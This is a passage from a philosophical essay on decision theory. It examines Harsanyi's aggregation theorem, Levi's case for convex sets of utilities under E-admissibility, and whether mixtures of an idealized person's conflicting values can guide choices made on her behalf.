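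Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, was concerned with a society. Suppose that each individual's preferences over lotteries maximize the expected value of some utility function, u₁ for the first person and so on up to uₙ. Suppose that society's preferences also maximize the expected value of a utility function, U. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, lists what follows from increasingly strong conditions:

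- If society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is, then U = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b for some constants, and the weights a₁ to aₙ can have any sign.
- If society also ranks p at least as high as q whenever everyone does, U has this form with no negative weights.
- If society also ranks p above q whenever everyone ranks p at least as high and someone ranks it higher, U has this form with only positive weights.

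The weights are unique, apart from multiplying them all by the same number, if for each person there are two lotteries between which only that person has a preference. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) points out that Harsanyi's 1955 proof used only the condition about indifference, so it did not determine the signs of the weights.

The signs matter for Ana. Treat u and v as two individuals, and suppose her friend wants a single ranking that gives the research post the value r, the clinic s and the part-time post t. Any such ranking can be written as bu + cv + k. Solving for the weights gives

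b = 5t − 2r − 3s and c = 5t − 3r − 2s.

The weight b is zero or more exactly when t is at least 0.4r + 0.6s, which means that the ranking puts C at least as high as a lottery with a 40% chance of the research post and a 60% chance of the clinic. Both versions of Ana rank C at least that high, because the lottery is worth 0.4 under u and 0.6 under v, while C is worth 0.6 under both. Swapping the two chances gives the condition for c. A ranking that respects these shared comparisons therefore can't have a negative weight. The function that rates A and B at 1 and C at 0 satisfies the condition about indifference, but it reverses the shared preference for C over the coin toss and has b = c = −5.

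If b and c are both zero, everything is ranked as equally good. Otherwise, we can divide by b + c and drop the constant, which gives au + (1−a)v with a = b/(b + c). So if the friend wants one expected-utility ranking that preserves every shared comparison and doesn't rank everything as equally good, the only candidates are u, v and their mixtures.

### From possible compromise to admissible extrapolation

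Harsanyi's theorem supports the premise that limits the set of admissible functions, but not the premise that every mixture is admissible. Levi states the second premise as an assumption that any function that could be permissible is permissible. A mixture that gives v a weight of 0.001 preserves every shared comparison, but that alone is not a reason for Ana's friend to act on the mixture.

Levi's own view of conflict makes the theorem harder for him to use. The theorem assumes that society has a complete ranking, and Levi criticizes the economist Kenneth Arrow for requiring society to resolve its conflicts in this way before choosing. If Ana's conflict can remain unresolved, nobody has to adopt a compromise ranking, so mixtures aren't admissible merely because any such ranking would be one. A defender could reply that a person in suspense should keep open every way the conflict might later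 be resolved. That is reasonable advice if Ana could come to hold the values that the mixture represents, but the theorem doesn't establish whether she could.

Mixtures preserve any comparison between two options or lotteries on which u and v agree, but not every agreement between them. For example, both versions of Ana agree that C isn't the best of the three, but C is the best under the even mixture.

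*A fungibility theorem*, an online post from 2013, presents a related theorem that doesn't assume a complete ranking. It considers one person whose values conflict, such as personal welfare, the family's welfare and the survival of civilization. If this person can randomize between policies for life, then any policy that can't be improved for one value without a loss to another maximizes some non-negatively weighted sum of the values. Commenters objected that the right weights may depend on which options are available. Someone who settles each conflict by a bargaining rule might act on different mixtures at different times. This gives Levi's view a little support, because such a person needs a range of mixtures, though not necessarily all of them.

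Some compromises don't correspond to any mixture. A comment on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, which applies the theorem to Yudkowsky's proposal for humanity, describes two parties, one that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and one that wants to turn it into staples. Each has a 30% chance of winning if they fight. Any settlement that leaves neither worse off than fighting must rank a 50–50 lottery above the certainty of either outcome, but an expected-utility ranking never puts a lottery above both of its prizes. If C weren't available, Ana's friend might likewise prefer a coin toss to either career because it gives both versions of Ana a fair chance. That preference is consistent with everything u and v agree on, but no mixture of them ranks the coin toss above both careers.

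### Sen's objection

Harsanyi thought his theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the sum of everyone's well-being. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem was "primarily a representation theorem". Its utilities describe how people choose between lotteries, and Sen saw no reason to assume that they also measure how well off people are.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap by supposing that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people have five units of well-being each, their utilities add up to about 4.47. If one has ten units and the other none, the sum is about 3.16. A utilitarian would rank the two outcomes equally because total well-being is ten in both. Someone who adds up the utilities would prefer the equal outcome, so the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem can hold even if utilitarianism is false.

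Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply by starting with a utilitarian observer, who ranks riskless outcomes by adding up people's welfare numbers. These numbers are defined without reference to lotteries. Each person's numbers put the outcomes in the same order as that person's preferences do, but the gaps between them may differ from the gaps between the person's utilities. Fleurbaey and Mongin crucially assume that the observer's ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking must then also follow a weighted sum of the people's utilities. Given some conditions about continuity and the diversity of people's preferences, the two sums can produce the same ranking only if each person's welfare number is a rescaling of that person's utility. Anyone else who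 meets Harsanyi's conditions therefore also maximizes a weighted sum of welfare, although the weights may be unequal.

In the square-root example, the crucial assumption fails. The utilitarian is indifferent between giving all ten units to the first person, giving them all to the second, and splitting them evenly. A weighted sum of square roots ranks the first two outcomes equally only if the weights are equal, and it then ranks the even split higher. This utilitarian can't maximize expected utility over lotteries and also defer to people's own attitudes to risk. The reply therefore works for utilitarians who accept that deference. Fleurbaey and Mongin say they know of no utilitarian who would dismiss Harsanyi's conditions as irrelevant, but they acknowledge serious objections to the conditions themselves.

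In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves questions whether there was ever a precise quantity of well-being that the utilities could fail to measure. She argues that before decision theory, "well-being" was probably indeterminate between several ways of assigning numbers to the same ranking. If so, Harsanyi could legitimately choose the one based on lotteries, and the dispute is mostly about what "well-being" means.

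Sen's objection weakens the case for mixtures less than it weakens the case for utilitarianism. E-admissibility uses only the ranking that each function produces, and Harsanyi's theorem correctly describes the rankings that preserve agreement. But the objection does undermine one defense of the even mixture, the claim that C brings Ana the greatest total benefit. The 0.6 reflects which gambles she would accept in place of C and doesn't measure how much good C would do her.

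### Keeping an open mind

Levi disagrees with the statisticians and philosophers Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish, who accept E-admissibility but don't require convexity. He doubts that anyone can settle such disputes about rationality without begging the question, and suggests keeping the standards of rationality as weak as possible. Although convexity is an additional standard, he defends it as a requirement not to rule things out. Omitting a mixture means taking a position against it, which a person suspending judgment has no grounds to do.

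The argument assumes that a function belongs in the set unless there is a reason to exclude it. That is plausible for George and Tony, who are deciding what to take seriously in their own deliberation. But an admissible extrapolation must have a legitimate claim to guide action on Ana's behalf, and an opponent can say that the mixture is left out simply because it lacks one.

The two cases also differ in practice. George and Tony give themselves more freedom by keeping an open mind, whereas Ana's friend gains more freedom over Ana's life, including permission to choose things that neither version of her would choose. This may be harmless with C, since both versions think fairly well of it, but the friend would also gain permission to pick the lopsided compromise worth 0.9 under u and only 0.2 under v.

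### Second best and second worst

Levi thinks that the contrast between second-best and second-worst compromises makes a strong case for convexity. It seems that George and Tony should be allowed to choose phased withdrawal if both put it closer to their best option than to their worst, but not if both put it closer to their worst. E-admissibility forbids it in both cases when applied only to their original opinions. Levi claims that once all the averages are included, the rule forbids phased withdrawal if and only if it is second worst, meaning below 0.5 for both men.

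Half of this claim is correct, since no average ranks a second-worst compromise first. But a compromise can also fail without being second worst.

| Value to George, value to Tony | Levi's description | x + y | Best under some mixture? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6, 0.6 | second best | 1.2 | yes |
| 0.4, 0.4 | second worst | 0.8 | no |
| 0.9, 0.2 | neither | 1.1 | yes |
| 0.9, 0.05 | neither | 0.95 | no |

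In the last row, phased withdrawal is worth 0.05 + 0.85a, where a is George's weight. It is at least as good as staying the course only if a is at most 1/3, and at least as good as immediate withdrawal only if a is at least about 0.51, so no weight satisfies both conditions. A lottery with a 92% chance of staying and an 8% chance of immediate withdrawal is better for both men, giving them utilities of 0.92 and 0.08.

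The correct threshold is x + y ≥ 1, as already derived for Ana. If we plot every possible pair of values in a square, Levi's version gives the wrong answer in a quarter of it. Correcting the threshold arguably improves his argument, since whether a compromise is permitted then depends on whether some lottery between the two favourites is better for both sides, rather than on the number 0.5. Forbidding a compromise worth 0.99 to each side is much harder to justify.

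However, the even mixture is enough to explain this contrast. It assigns 0.5 to each favourite and (x + y)/2 to the compromise, so it ranks the compromise first, or tied for first, exactly when x + y is at least 1. Someone could add only that mixture to the set and still agree with Levi about every three-way choice of this kind.

When there are more options, mixtures other than the even one matter too. Suppose Ana's friend can also choose between two compromises, one worth 0.7 under both u and v and the other worth 0.95 under u and 0.4 under v. The even mixture ranks the balanced compromise higher, by 0.7 to 0.675. A mixture with a weight of 0.7 on u ranks the lopsided compromise first, at 0.785, so no lottery over the other options is better for both versions of Ana. If only u, v and the even mixture were admissible, the friend would still be forbidden to choose the lopsided compromise.

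We can construct a case like this with three offers for any weight a strictly between 0 and 1. The first two are equally good under the mixture with that weight, but one is better under u and the other is better under v. The third has values halfway between theirs. It ties for best under that mixture and is not best under any other, but no lottery between the first two is better than it for both versions of Ana. If E-admissibility should forbid an option only when some lottery over the others is better under both u and v, then every mixture has to be in the set. This principle is close to Heller's axiom, and Bradley's reply about unavailable lotteries applies to it too.

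## Why hold that some mixtures should be excluded?

Averaging two opinions can remove something they agree on. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, who disagree with Levi about convexity, give an example involving probabilities. Two medical experts agree that the weather is unrelated to a patient's allergy, but in every mixture of their opinions the weather and the allergy are related. If mixing can do the same to values, Ana's friend may have a reason to exclude some mixtures.

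### What choices reveal about a set of probabilities

People's choices from menus of more than two options can justify using a set of probability functions smaller than its convex hull, though choices between two options cannot. According to *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence*, researchers long agreed almost unanimously that no behaviour could justify this. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that for any probability function, there is a short menu from which E-admissibility permits every option exactly when that function belongs to the set.

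The committee's members put the chance of severe warming at 0.2 and 0.6. We can test whether 0.4 is also in the set by offering a choice between 0.4 for certain, a bet that pays 1 if the warming happens, and a bet that pays 2/3 if it doesn't.

| Chance of warming | 0.4 for certain | 1 if it happens | 2/3 if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.53 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
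| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.27 |

All three options tie when the chance of warming is exactly 0.4. If the chance is lower, the bet against warming is better than the sure amount, and if it is higher, the bet on warming is better. E-admissibility therefore permits the sure 0.4 only if the set contains the value 0.4.

The same method works with more than two states. The sure option pays the smallest non-zero probability that the function gives to any state, and a bet on each state pays that amount divided by the state's own probability. All the options then tie under the function we are testing. Any other function must give some state a higher probability, which makes the bet on that state better than the sure option. (States with a probability of zero need a slightly different bet.)

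Levi is right that leaving out a mixture means taking a position. But including it also has consequences that might be unacceptable to everyone whose opinions went into it.

### The weather and the allergy

In the medical example, treatment T1 works only if the patient is not allergic, and T2 works only if the patient is allergic. A third plan, T3, is to give T1 if the day is cloudy and T2 if it is sunny, with 0.01 subtracted for using the weather.

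| | Allergic, sunny | Allergic, cloudy | Not allergic, sunny | Not allergic, cloudy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utility of T1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Utility of T2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of T3 | 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| Probability, expert 1 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Probability, expert 2 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Probability, even mixture | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

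Expert 1 gives the allergy a chance of 0.4 and sunshine a chance of 0.2. Expert 2 gives them chances of 0.6 and 0.8. Each treats the two as independent, so each multiplies their chances to get the chance of both, and neither would change their estimate for the allergy after learning whether the day is sunny. Under the even mixture, the chance of an allergy is 0.5 overall but 0.56 if the day is sunny. The expected utilities are as follows.

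| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Even mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| T2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| T3 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

If the set contains only the two experts' functions, E-admissibility forbids T3. Seidenfeld and colleagues think this is the right result, because choosing T3 means paying to base a medical decision on something medically irrelevant. If the set is convex, E-admissibility permits T3, because T3 is best for any weight on expert 1 between 0.25 and 0.75.

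A short calculation shows when mixing creates such a link. Let the experts' chances of an allergy be g₁ and g₂, and their chances of sunshine s₁ and s₂. In a mixture with weight a on expert 1, the chance of both together exceeds the product of the two separate chances by

a(1−a)(g₁ − g₂)(s₁ − s₂).

For the even mixture this is 0.25 × (−0.2) × (−0.6) = 0.03, the gap between 0.28 and 0.5 × 0.5. Unless a is 0 or 1, the link disappears only if the experts agree about the allergy or about the weather.

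The expected utilities follow the same pattern as in Ana's choice, with T3 in place of the part-time post. Both experts prefer T3 to a coin toss between T1 and T2, which each values at 0.5, but their reasons conflict. Expert 1 expects clouds and thinks T3 has an 80% chance of leading to T1, while expert 2 expects sunshine and thinks it has an 80% chance of leading to T2. Each prefers T3 because they expect the weather to lead to the treatment they favour. If they agreed about the weather, T3 would be an ordinary lottery between the two treatments with a fee attached. The two versions of Ana have the same beliefs, so their preference for the part-time post doesn't depend on such a disagreement.

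Maximality has the same problem. It permits T3 even when the set contains only the two experts' functions, because neither T1 nor T2 is better than T3 according to both functions. Someone who adopts maximality so that Ana's friend can choose C without any mixtures must therefore accept the weather plan too.

### Betting against a mixture

The conflict between independence and convexity was known before this example. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (Kyburg and Pittarelli, 1992; online 2013) credits the simplest version to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In 1987, Jeffrey pointed out that the set of all probability functions under which two given propositions are irrelevant to each other is not convex.

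Kyburg and Pittarelli also argue that acting on a mixture can cost money. Suppose someone thinks that the tosses of a coin are independent and that the chance of heads is somewhere from 0.1 to 0.5. The even mixture of the two extremes gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.13, and heads followed by tails a probability of 0.17. By those odds, it is fair to pay $13 for a ticket that returns $100 on two heads, and to sell for $25.50 a ticket that returns $150 on heads followed by tails. If the true chance of heads is p, an opponent who takes the other side of both bets gains on average

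−250p² + 150p − 12.5

dollars each time. This is zero when p is 0.1 or 0.5 and positive everywhere in between, with a peak of $10 at 0.3. The person's odds are coherent, in that no combination of bets at those odds is certain to lose on a single occasion, but Kyburg and Pittarelli conclude that the person is almost sure to lose in the long run.

However, odds that respect independence are open to the same attack. Suppose the person settles on 0.3 as the chance of heads, which makes the two probabilities 0.09 and 0.21. The opponent buys the first ticket for $9 and sells the second for $31.50. The opponent's average gain is 250(p − 0.3)², which is positive for every chance of heads except 0.3.

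Some mixtures are safer, such as an equal mixture of the chances 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. For any bets on two tosses, the opponent's average gain is a quadratic function of p. If the mixture rates the bets as fair, the gains at those three chances add up to zero. So either the opponent loses on average at one of them, or the gain is zero at all three. In the second case the gain is zero everywhere, because a quadratic that is zero at three points is zero everywhere. The opponent therefore can't profit without risking a loss. The betting argument shows that it is dangerous to keep offering the same odds on a coin of unknown bias, but not that mixtures are especially dangerous.

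Kyburg and Pittarelli make a more useful remark about combining expert opinions. Sometimes the independence in an expert's probabilities is a numerical artifact, and losing it is not a flaw in an averaging method. In other cases the experts intend the independence, and may have relied on it when working out their probabilities. Kyburg and Pittarelli note that judgments of independence often rest on reliable knowledge about causes. A mixture of the medical experts' opinions discards something both had good reason to believe.

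### How Levi can reply

Seidenfeld and colleagues acknowledge in the 2010 version of their paper that Levi sees the medical example "in a different light". Levi denies that suspending judgment consists in wondering which expert is right. One natural defence of the mixture therefore doesn't fit his view, namely that a sunny day is evidence for trusting expert 2, who predicted sunshine and also thinks an allergy likely.

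He can instead treat irrelevance as a property of the whole set. *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* explains that, by his definition, one matter is irrelevant to another if learning about the first leaves the set of probabilities for the second unchanged. The convex set in the medical example meets this definition. Before anyone looks at the sky, the chance of an allergy ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. Seeing sunshine changes the probability under the even mixture from 0.5 to 0.56 and under the other mixtures too, but together they still cover the range from 0.4 to 0.6, as they do after seeing clouds. *Independence Concepts for Convex Sets of Probabilities* (2013) similarly distinguishes requiring each probability function to factorize from requiring this of the convex set as a whole.

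This definition allows Levi to agree with the experts that the weather is irrelevant, but he and they would still permit different choices. *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* describes a menu of five options that can show the difference. One option is to decline all bets. Two are bets for and against the allergy that count only if the day is sunny, at odds that are fair if the chance of an allergy is 0.56. The last two are bets for and against it that count only if the day is cloudy, at odds that are fair if the chance is 0.44. Under the even mixture all five options are worth zero, so the convex set permits declining, but the set with only the experts' two functions forbids it because each expert would rather take one of the bets.

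Levi's other possible reply concerns the order of events. T3 is a plan that someone adopts before seeing the weather. Suppose instead that the doctor can choose a treatment now, or pay 0.01 to learn the weather and then choose. Seidenfeld and colleagues think that the doctor must not pay, whether or not the set is convex, and they believe Levi would agree. Learning the weather would not help with the decision, because the chance of an allergy would still range from 0.4 to 0.6 and E-admissibility would still permit both treatments.

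This limits the objection to plans that people commit to in advance. But it is strange to let a doctor commit to acting according to the weather while forbidding the doctor to give up as much just to learn the weather.

### Where to live and what work to do

To see whether mixing can damage values in a similar way, suppose Ana's friend is now considering combinations of place and work. Two ways of idealizing her lead to utility functions u₁ and u₂, each the product of a factor for place and a factor for work. In u₁, the place factor is 2 for living abroad and 1 for living at home, and the work factor is 4 for research and 1 for clinical work. In u₂, the place factor is 1 for abroad and 2 for home, and the work factor is 1 for research and 4 for clinical work.

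| Combination | u₁ | u₂ | Even mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research abroad | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Clinical work abroad | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Research at home | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Clinical work at home | 1 | 8 | 4.5 |

Under u₁, living abroad is better than living at home whatever work Ana does, and under u₂, living at home is always better. Both functions also rank the two kinds of work in the same order wherever she lives. Under the even mixture, however, living abroad is better if she does research, and living at home is better if she does clinical work. So where she prefers to live depends on her work under the mixture, but not under u₁ or u₂.

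This only partly resembles the case of the weather and the allergy. In the medical example, every mixture with a positive weight on each expert creates a link. Here the preference about place changes with the work only if the weight on u₁ is between 0.2 and 0.8. Living abroad is always better if the weight is above 0.8, and living at home is always better if it is below 0.2.

A deeper difference is that the experts see no connection between weather and allergies, whereas under u₁ and u₂ the value of each place already depends on Ana's work. Under u₁, going abroad adds 4 units if she does research but only 1 if she does clinical work. Under u₂, staying at home adds 1 unit if she does research and 4 if she does clinical work. An equal mixture of the two therefore favors going abroad if she does research and staying at home if she does clinical work, although each function alone favors the same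 place for both kinds of work.

Under both functions, a coin toss between research abroad and clinical work at home is worth 4.5, while one between research at home and clinical work abroad is worth 3. Each coin toss gives Ana an even chance of either place and an even chance of either kind of work, but both versions of her prefer the one in which research goes with living abroad. The mixture's ranking reflects this shared preference, so an opponent can't dismiss it as a by-product of averaging.

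If u₁ and u₂ were sums instead of products, no such connection would exist, and mixing wouldn't create one. Suppose one function is f₁(place) + g₁(work) and the other is f₂(place) + g₂(work). Their mixture is

[af₁(place) + (1−a)f₂(place)] + [ag₁(work) + (1−a)g₂(work)],

which is again one term for place plus one term for work. The benefit of moving abroad is the same in every job. So additivity across attributes survives mixing, and an opponent who wants to exclude a mixture for linking place with work has no case when the original functions are additive.

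### Impatient and patient versions

In a second case, two idealized versions of Ana differ only in how they discount later benefits. One multiplies a benefit's value by 0.5 for each year of delay, and the other by 0.9. Ana's friend can secure her a benefit worth 1 now or one worth 1.35 next year. The friend will also face a choice between securing her a benefit worth 1 next year and one worth 1.35 in two years.

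| Benefit | Factor 0.5 | Factor 0.9 | Even mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 now | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.35 next year | 0.675 | 1.215 | 0.945 |
| 1 next year | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 1.35 in two years | 0.3375 | 1.0935 | 0.7155 |

The impatient version takes the earlier benefit in both choices, and the patient version takes the later one in both. The even mixture ranks the earlier benefit higher in the first choice and the later benefit higher in the second. Both versions, but not the mixture, have a property that economists call stationarity, which means that delaying two benefits by the same amount never changes their order.

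The mixture ranks distant benefits almost exactly as the patient version does because the impatient version's share of the total shrinks faster. After ten years, a benefit keeps about 35% of its value under the factor 0.9 but only 0.1% under the factor 0.5. In 1998, the economist Martin Weitzman argued similarly that if we are uncertain about the discount rate and average the discount factors, the lowest rate dominates in the far future. The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv later proved that when the members of a group discount at different constant rates, any way of combining their utilities must be inconsistent over time if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't simply follow one member.

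But a mixture with fixed weights is one consistent utility function over the whole history of Ana's life. Today it ranks 1.35 in two years above 1 next year, by 0.7155 to 0.7. If her friend uses the same function next year, these values stay the same and the friend carries out the plan. The friend abandons the plan only by starting again next year with equal weights, which makes the comparison 0.945 against 1. Jackson and Yariv's kind of inconsistency comes from re-evaluating the options from each new date.

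The drawback of keeping the weights fixed is that the date on which the friend formed the average matters permanently. Evaluated from next year's standpoint, the original mixture gives the patient version about 64% of the weight. The even mixture of the medical experts changes in much the same way when the day turns out sunny, since updating on the sunshine raises the weight on expert 2 from 50% to 80%. But that change is due to evidence, whereas in Ana's case a year has passed and nobody has learned anything that favours patience.

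### Which shared features matter

In the medical example, a mixture preserves every comparison on which the two functions agree but still conflicts with something both experts believe for good reason. If the same can happen with values, a mixture may be inadmissible even if it respects all of Ana's shared preferences.

An opponent of mixtures can't insist on preserving every shared feature, however, and needs to say which ones matter. If the even mixture in Ana's original choice should be excluded just because it ranks the part-time post first, unlike u and v, we could exclude any other mixture for lacking some property that u and v share, such as being identical to either u or v.

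We can start with Kyburg and Pittarelli's distinction between intended features and numerical artifacts. Suppose the patient and the impatient Ana have both concluded, after reflection, that no calendar date deserves special treatment. The mixture gives the starting date special treatment, so it conflicts with their shared conclusion. If they instead just happen to discount at constant rates and have no view about whether they should, the loss of stationarity is a weak reason to exclude the mixture. Their utility functions are the same in both cases, so Ana's friend has to look at the reasoning that led to those functions to tell the cases apart.

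The parallel with belief is weaker here. Facts about what causes allergies determine whether the experts' judgment of independence is correct, so someone who knows those facts can say that the mixture is wrong about the patient. It is harder to find anything outside Ana's own attitudes that could make it a mistake for her preference about place to depend on her work, and many people would think such a preference sensible.

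Ana's own choices could provide a more direct reason to exclude some mixtures. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* shows how to find the largest set of probabilities consistent with the options a person rejects. This set need not be convex. Rejecting an option from a menu of three means that under each probability in the set, at least one of the other two is better, but which one can vary, so the set can consist of separate pieces.

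The same reasoning applies to utilities. Suppose Ana can't decide between the research post and the clinic but is sure, after careful thought, that she would not take the part-time post if both of the others were available. If her friend accepts this as a constraint on the admissible extrapolations, every mixture with a weight on u from 0.4 to 0.6 is excluded, because each ranks the part-time post first or tied for first. Mixtures with weights outside that range can stay, so her rejection would justify a gap in the middle of the set but would not reduce the set to u and v alone.

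## Could any idealized version of the person hold the mixed values?

One way to settle whether a mixture of u and v is admissible is to look for a version of Ana who would hold it. Whether her friend needs to do so depends on what the set of extrapolations is for. It could be:

- a *list of selves*, which contains what Ana would want under each acceptable way of idealizing her
- a *list of compatible rankings*, which contains every complete ranking that preserves the preferences u and v share
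- a *list of open answers*, which contains the rankings between which Ana has not chosen.

Mixtures of u and v are compatible rankings by definition, and by Harsanyi's theorem the only others are u and v themselves. The friend doesn't have to find an idealized version of Ana who holds a mixture, but compatibility isn't enough to make a ranking a guide to action.

### An Ana who knows both lives

Suppose now that u describes what Ana would want after living the research life, and v what she would want after running the clinic. The obvious candidate for a third self is an Ana who knows what each life is like to live. Philosophers have argued about whether such a person is possible, because one theory of well-being relies on her. According to that theory, what is good for a person is what she would want if fully informed.

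Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable. Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88 explain part of the argument in a LessWrong post. Sobel holds that we can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. The best remedy he can find is amnesia. Ana would spend a career in research, forget it, run the clinic, forget that too, and then recover all her memories at once. But she would then remember the clinic as someone who had also been a researcher, and might no longer be able to judge either life as she had while living it. Sobel adds that the process might drive her insane.

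Even if the process worked, it would add at most one mixture to the list of selves, and a supporter of convexity needs all of them to be on it. The ranking of options held by the Ana who remembers everything need not lie between u and v. If it preserved every preference they share, it would have to be u, v or a mixture of them.

Connie Rosati raised a different doubt in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle, whereas choosing between licorice and peach ice cream doesn't change your tastes. To appreciate either life fully, you normally have to be a certain sort of person already. Rosati thinks that an adviser who could fully appreciate both would be so adaptable that she would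 have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

An adviser like that doesn't hold the even mixture, because giving u and v equal weight is a definite outlook and she doesn't have one. Neither she nor an Ana who held the mixture would prefer the research post to the clinic, or the clinic to the research post. But suppose we improve the research post slightly, so that it is worth 1.05 under u and still 0 under v. The even mixture now assigns it 0.525 and the clinic 0.5, so Ana would prefer the research post, while the chameleon would still have no preference.

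Norlin points out that Rosati doesn't show such an adviser to be impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to problems. Rosati's arguments also apply only if full information means everything there is to know about the options, rather than everything the person is capable of knowing. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's argument by the online writer Gwern, collects other replies. Stephen Campbell accepts that an informed self would compare lives imprecisely, but thinks this is good enough, since we compare flavours of ice cream imprecisely too. Anton Tupa thinks someone could assess a life correctly without adopting the point of view of the person who lives it.

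These replies matter more to the theory of well-being than to the question about mixtures. The theory requires a judge who gets the comparison right, but the list of selves requires only a version of Ana who has the mixed preferences and reached them in an acceptable way. Most people weigh family against work without having lived every version of both. Sobel and Rosati therefore cast doubt on only one of the ways Ana could come to have mixed preferences.

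### What a mixed Ana would prefer

If Ana has only her three original options, we can infer very little from the even mixture about the person who holds it. It assigns 0.5 each to the research post and the clinic, and 0.6 to the part-time post. If we subtract 0.5 and multiply by 10, the values become 0, 0 and 1. A version of Ana who cared nothing for research or the clinic and wanted only free afternoons could have the same utility function.

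Suppose Ana has a fourth option, giving up both kinds of work and living on her savings, which is worth 0 under both u and v. The Ana who wants free afternoons would probably choose it, but the Ana with the even mixture would rank it last. The Ana with the even mixture would also be indifferent between the research post for certain and a lottery with a 5/6 chance of the part-time post and a 1/6 chance of giving up work, because 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5. So the friend can't recognize a mixed self by her fondness for the compromise alone, because a mixed self must also care about both things that the compromise combines.

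Such a person is easiest to imagine when u and v differ only in the values they assign to the same goods. Suppose the research Ana values a month of research at 4 and a month of clinical work at 1, and the clinic Ana has these numbers reversed. The even mixture assigns 2.5 to a month of either, so someone who held it would trade a month of one for a month of the other. Many people are like that, and the Ana who took the part-time post and did some of each might become one of them.

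The friend would have to check, though, because people don't always come to prefer the life they lead. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if they marry and being married if they don't. The Ana with the part-time post might similarly wish she had committed to either career.

Mixtures are also plausible when u and v come from different ways of presenting the same facts. In the 1970s the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant information. David Velleman objected in 1988 that no single way of presenting information is ideal. The same facts can move a person differently as statistics, photographs or a story. If u comes from an Ana who read the clinic's accounts and v from one who met its patients, the friend can imagine an Ana who did some of both.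 How strongly each presentation affected her would depend on details that nobody has a good reason to settle one way rather than another, so her weights on u and v could take many values.

A continuity argument would show that, for every mixture of u and v, some idealized version of Ana holds it. Suppose we can change the imagined history in small steps, from a career spent in research to one spent at the clinic, and that small changes in the history make only small changes in what Ana ends up wanting. Suppose too that every version of Ana in this series keeps all the preferences that u and v share, and that none is indifferent to everything. Each version must then hold u, v or a mixture of them. The weight on u changes continuously from 1 to 0, so it takes every value in between.

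The assumptions are strong. An Ana who divided her time might learn to hate dividing it, and value each full-time job at 0.5 but the part-time post at only 0.3. She would then prefer the coin toss to the part-time post. Since u and v both rank the part-time post above the coin toss, her utility function would not be a mixture of them. People's values can also change abruptly. If Ana would keep a researcher's values through nine years at the clinic and adopt a clinician's in the tenth, there may be no version of her with values in between.

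### Vocations and prohibitions

Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, describes an environmentalist who might become a marine biologist, a conservationist or a violent eco-terrorist once she is fully informed and consistent. Horne expects the biologist and the conservationist to get along, but the conservationist would be horrified by the terrorist, who would despise the conservationist's comfortable life. We can easily picture someone whose values fall between the biologist's and the conservationist's. A mixture of the conservationist and the terrorist might favour sabotage that hurts nobody. Some people would choose that, but it doesn't follow that this environmentalist would become one of them under any acceptable idealization.

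Ana's two selves are more like the first pair. Both value the part-time post at 0.6, so the research Ana would choose it over a gamble with a 59% chance of going abroad and a 41% chance of the clinic, which nobody with an all-consuming vocation would do.

Suppose instead that the research Ana has such a vocation. She thinks research done two days a week is hardly research, and values the part-time post at only 0.1. The clinic Ana is easy-going and values it at 0.95. The even mixture gives the part-time post 0.525 and each full-time job 0.5, so the part-time post ranks first. Someone with the mixed values would need to have half of the research Ana's commitment, and it isn't clear that the commitment can be halved. Research is a vocation for her partly because she won't treat it as one good among several. Someone who weighs it evenly against life at home has an interest in research rather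 than a weaker form of the same vocation.

If both selves had vocations and valued the part-time post at 0.1, no mixture would rank it first, so the friend could leave open whether any idealized self could hold the mixed values.

A strict prohibition is even harder to mix. Imagine that the clinic Ana believes she must never sell the clinic, whatever she might gain. No ordinary utility function can express this if other gains can be arbitrarily large, because any finite penalty for selling could be outweighed. If we use a finite penalty anyway, the even mixture halves it, and a large enough gain would lead her to sell, which the prohibition was meant to rule out. If we make the penalty infinite, every mixture that gives v any weight, even one in a million, also has an infinite penalty and forbids the sale. Neither mixture describes an Ana who is halfway to believing that selling is forbidden.

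### What Ana has left open

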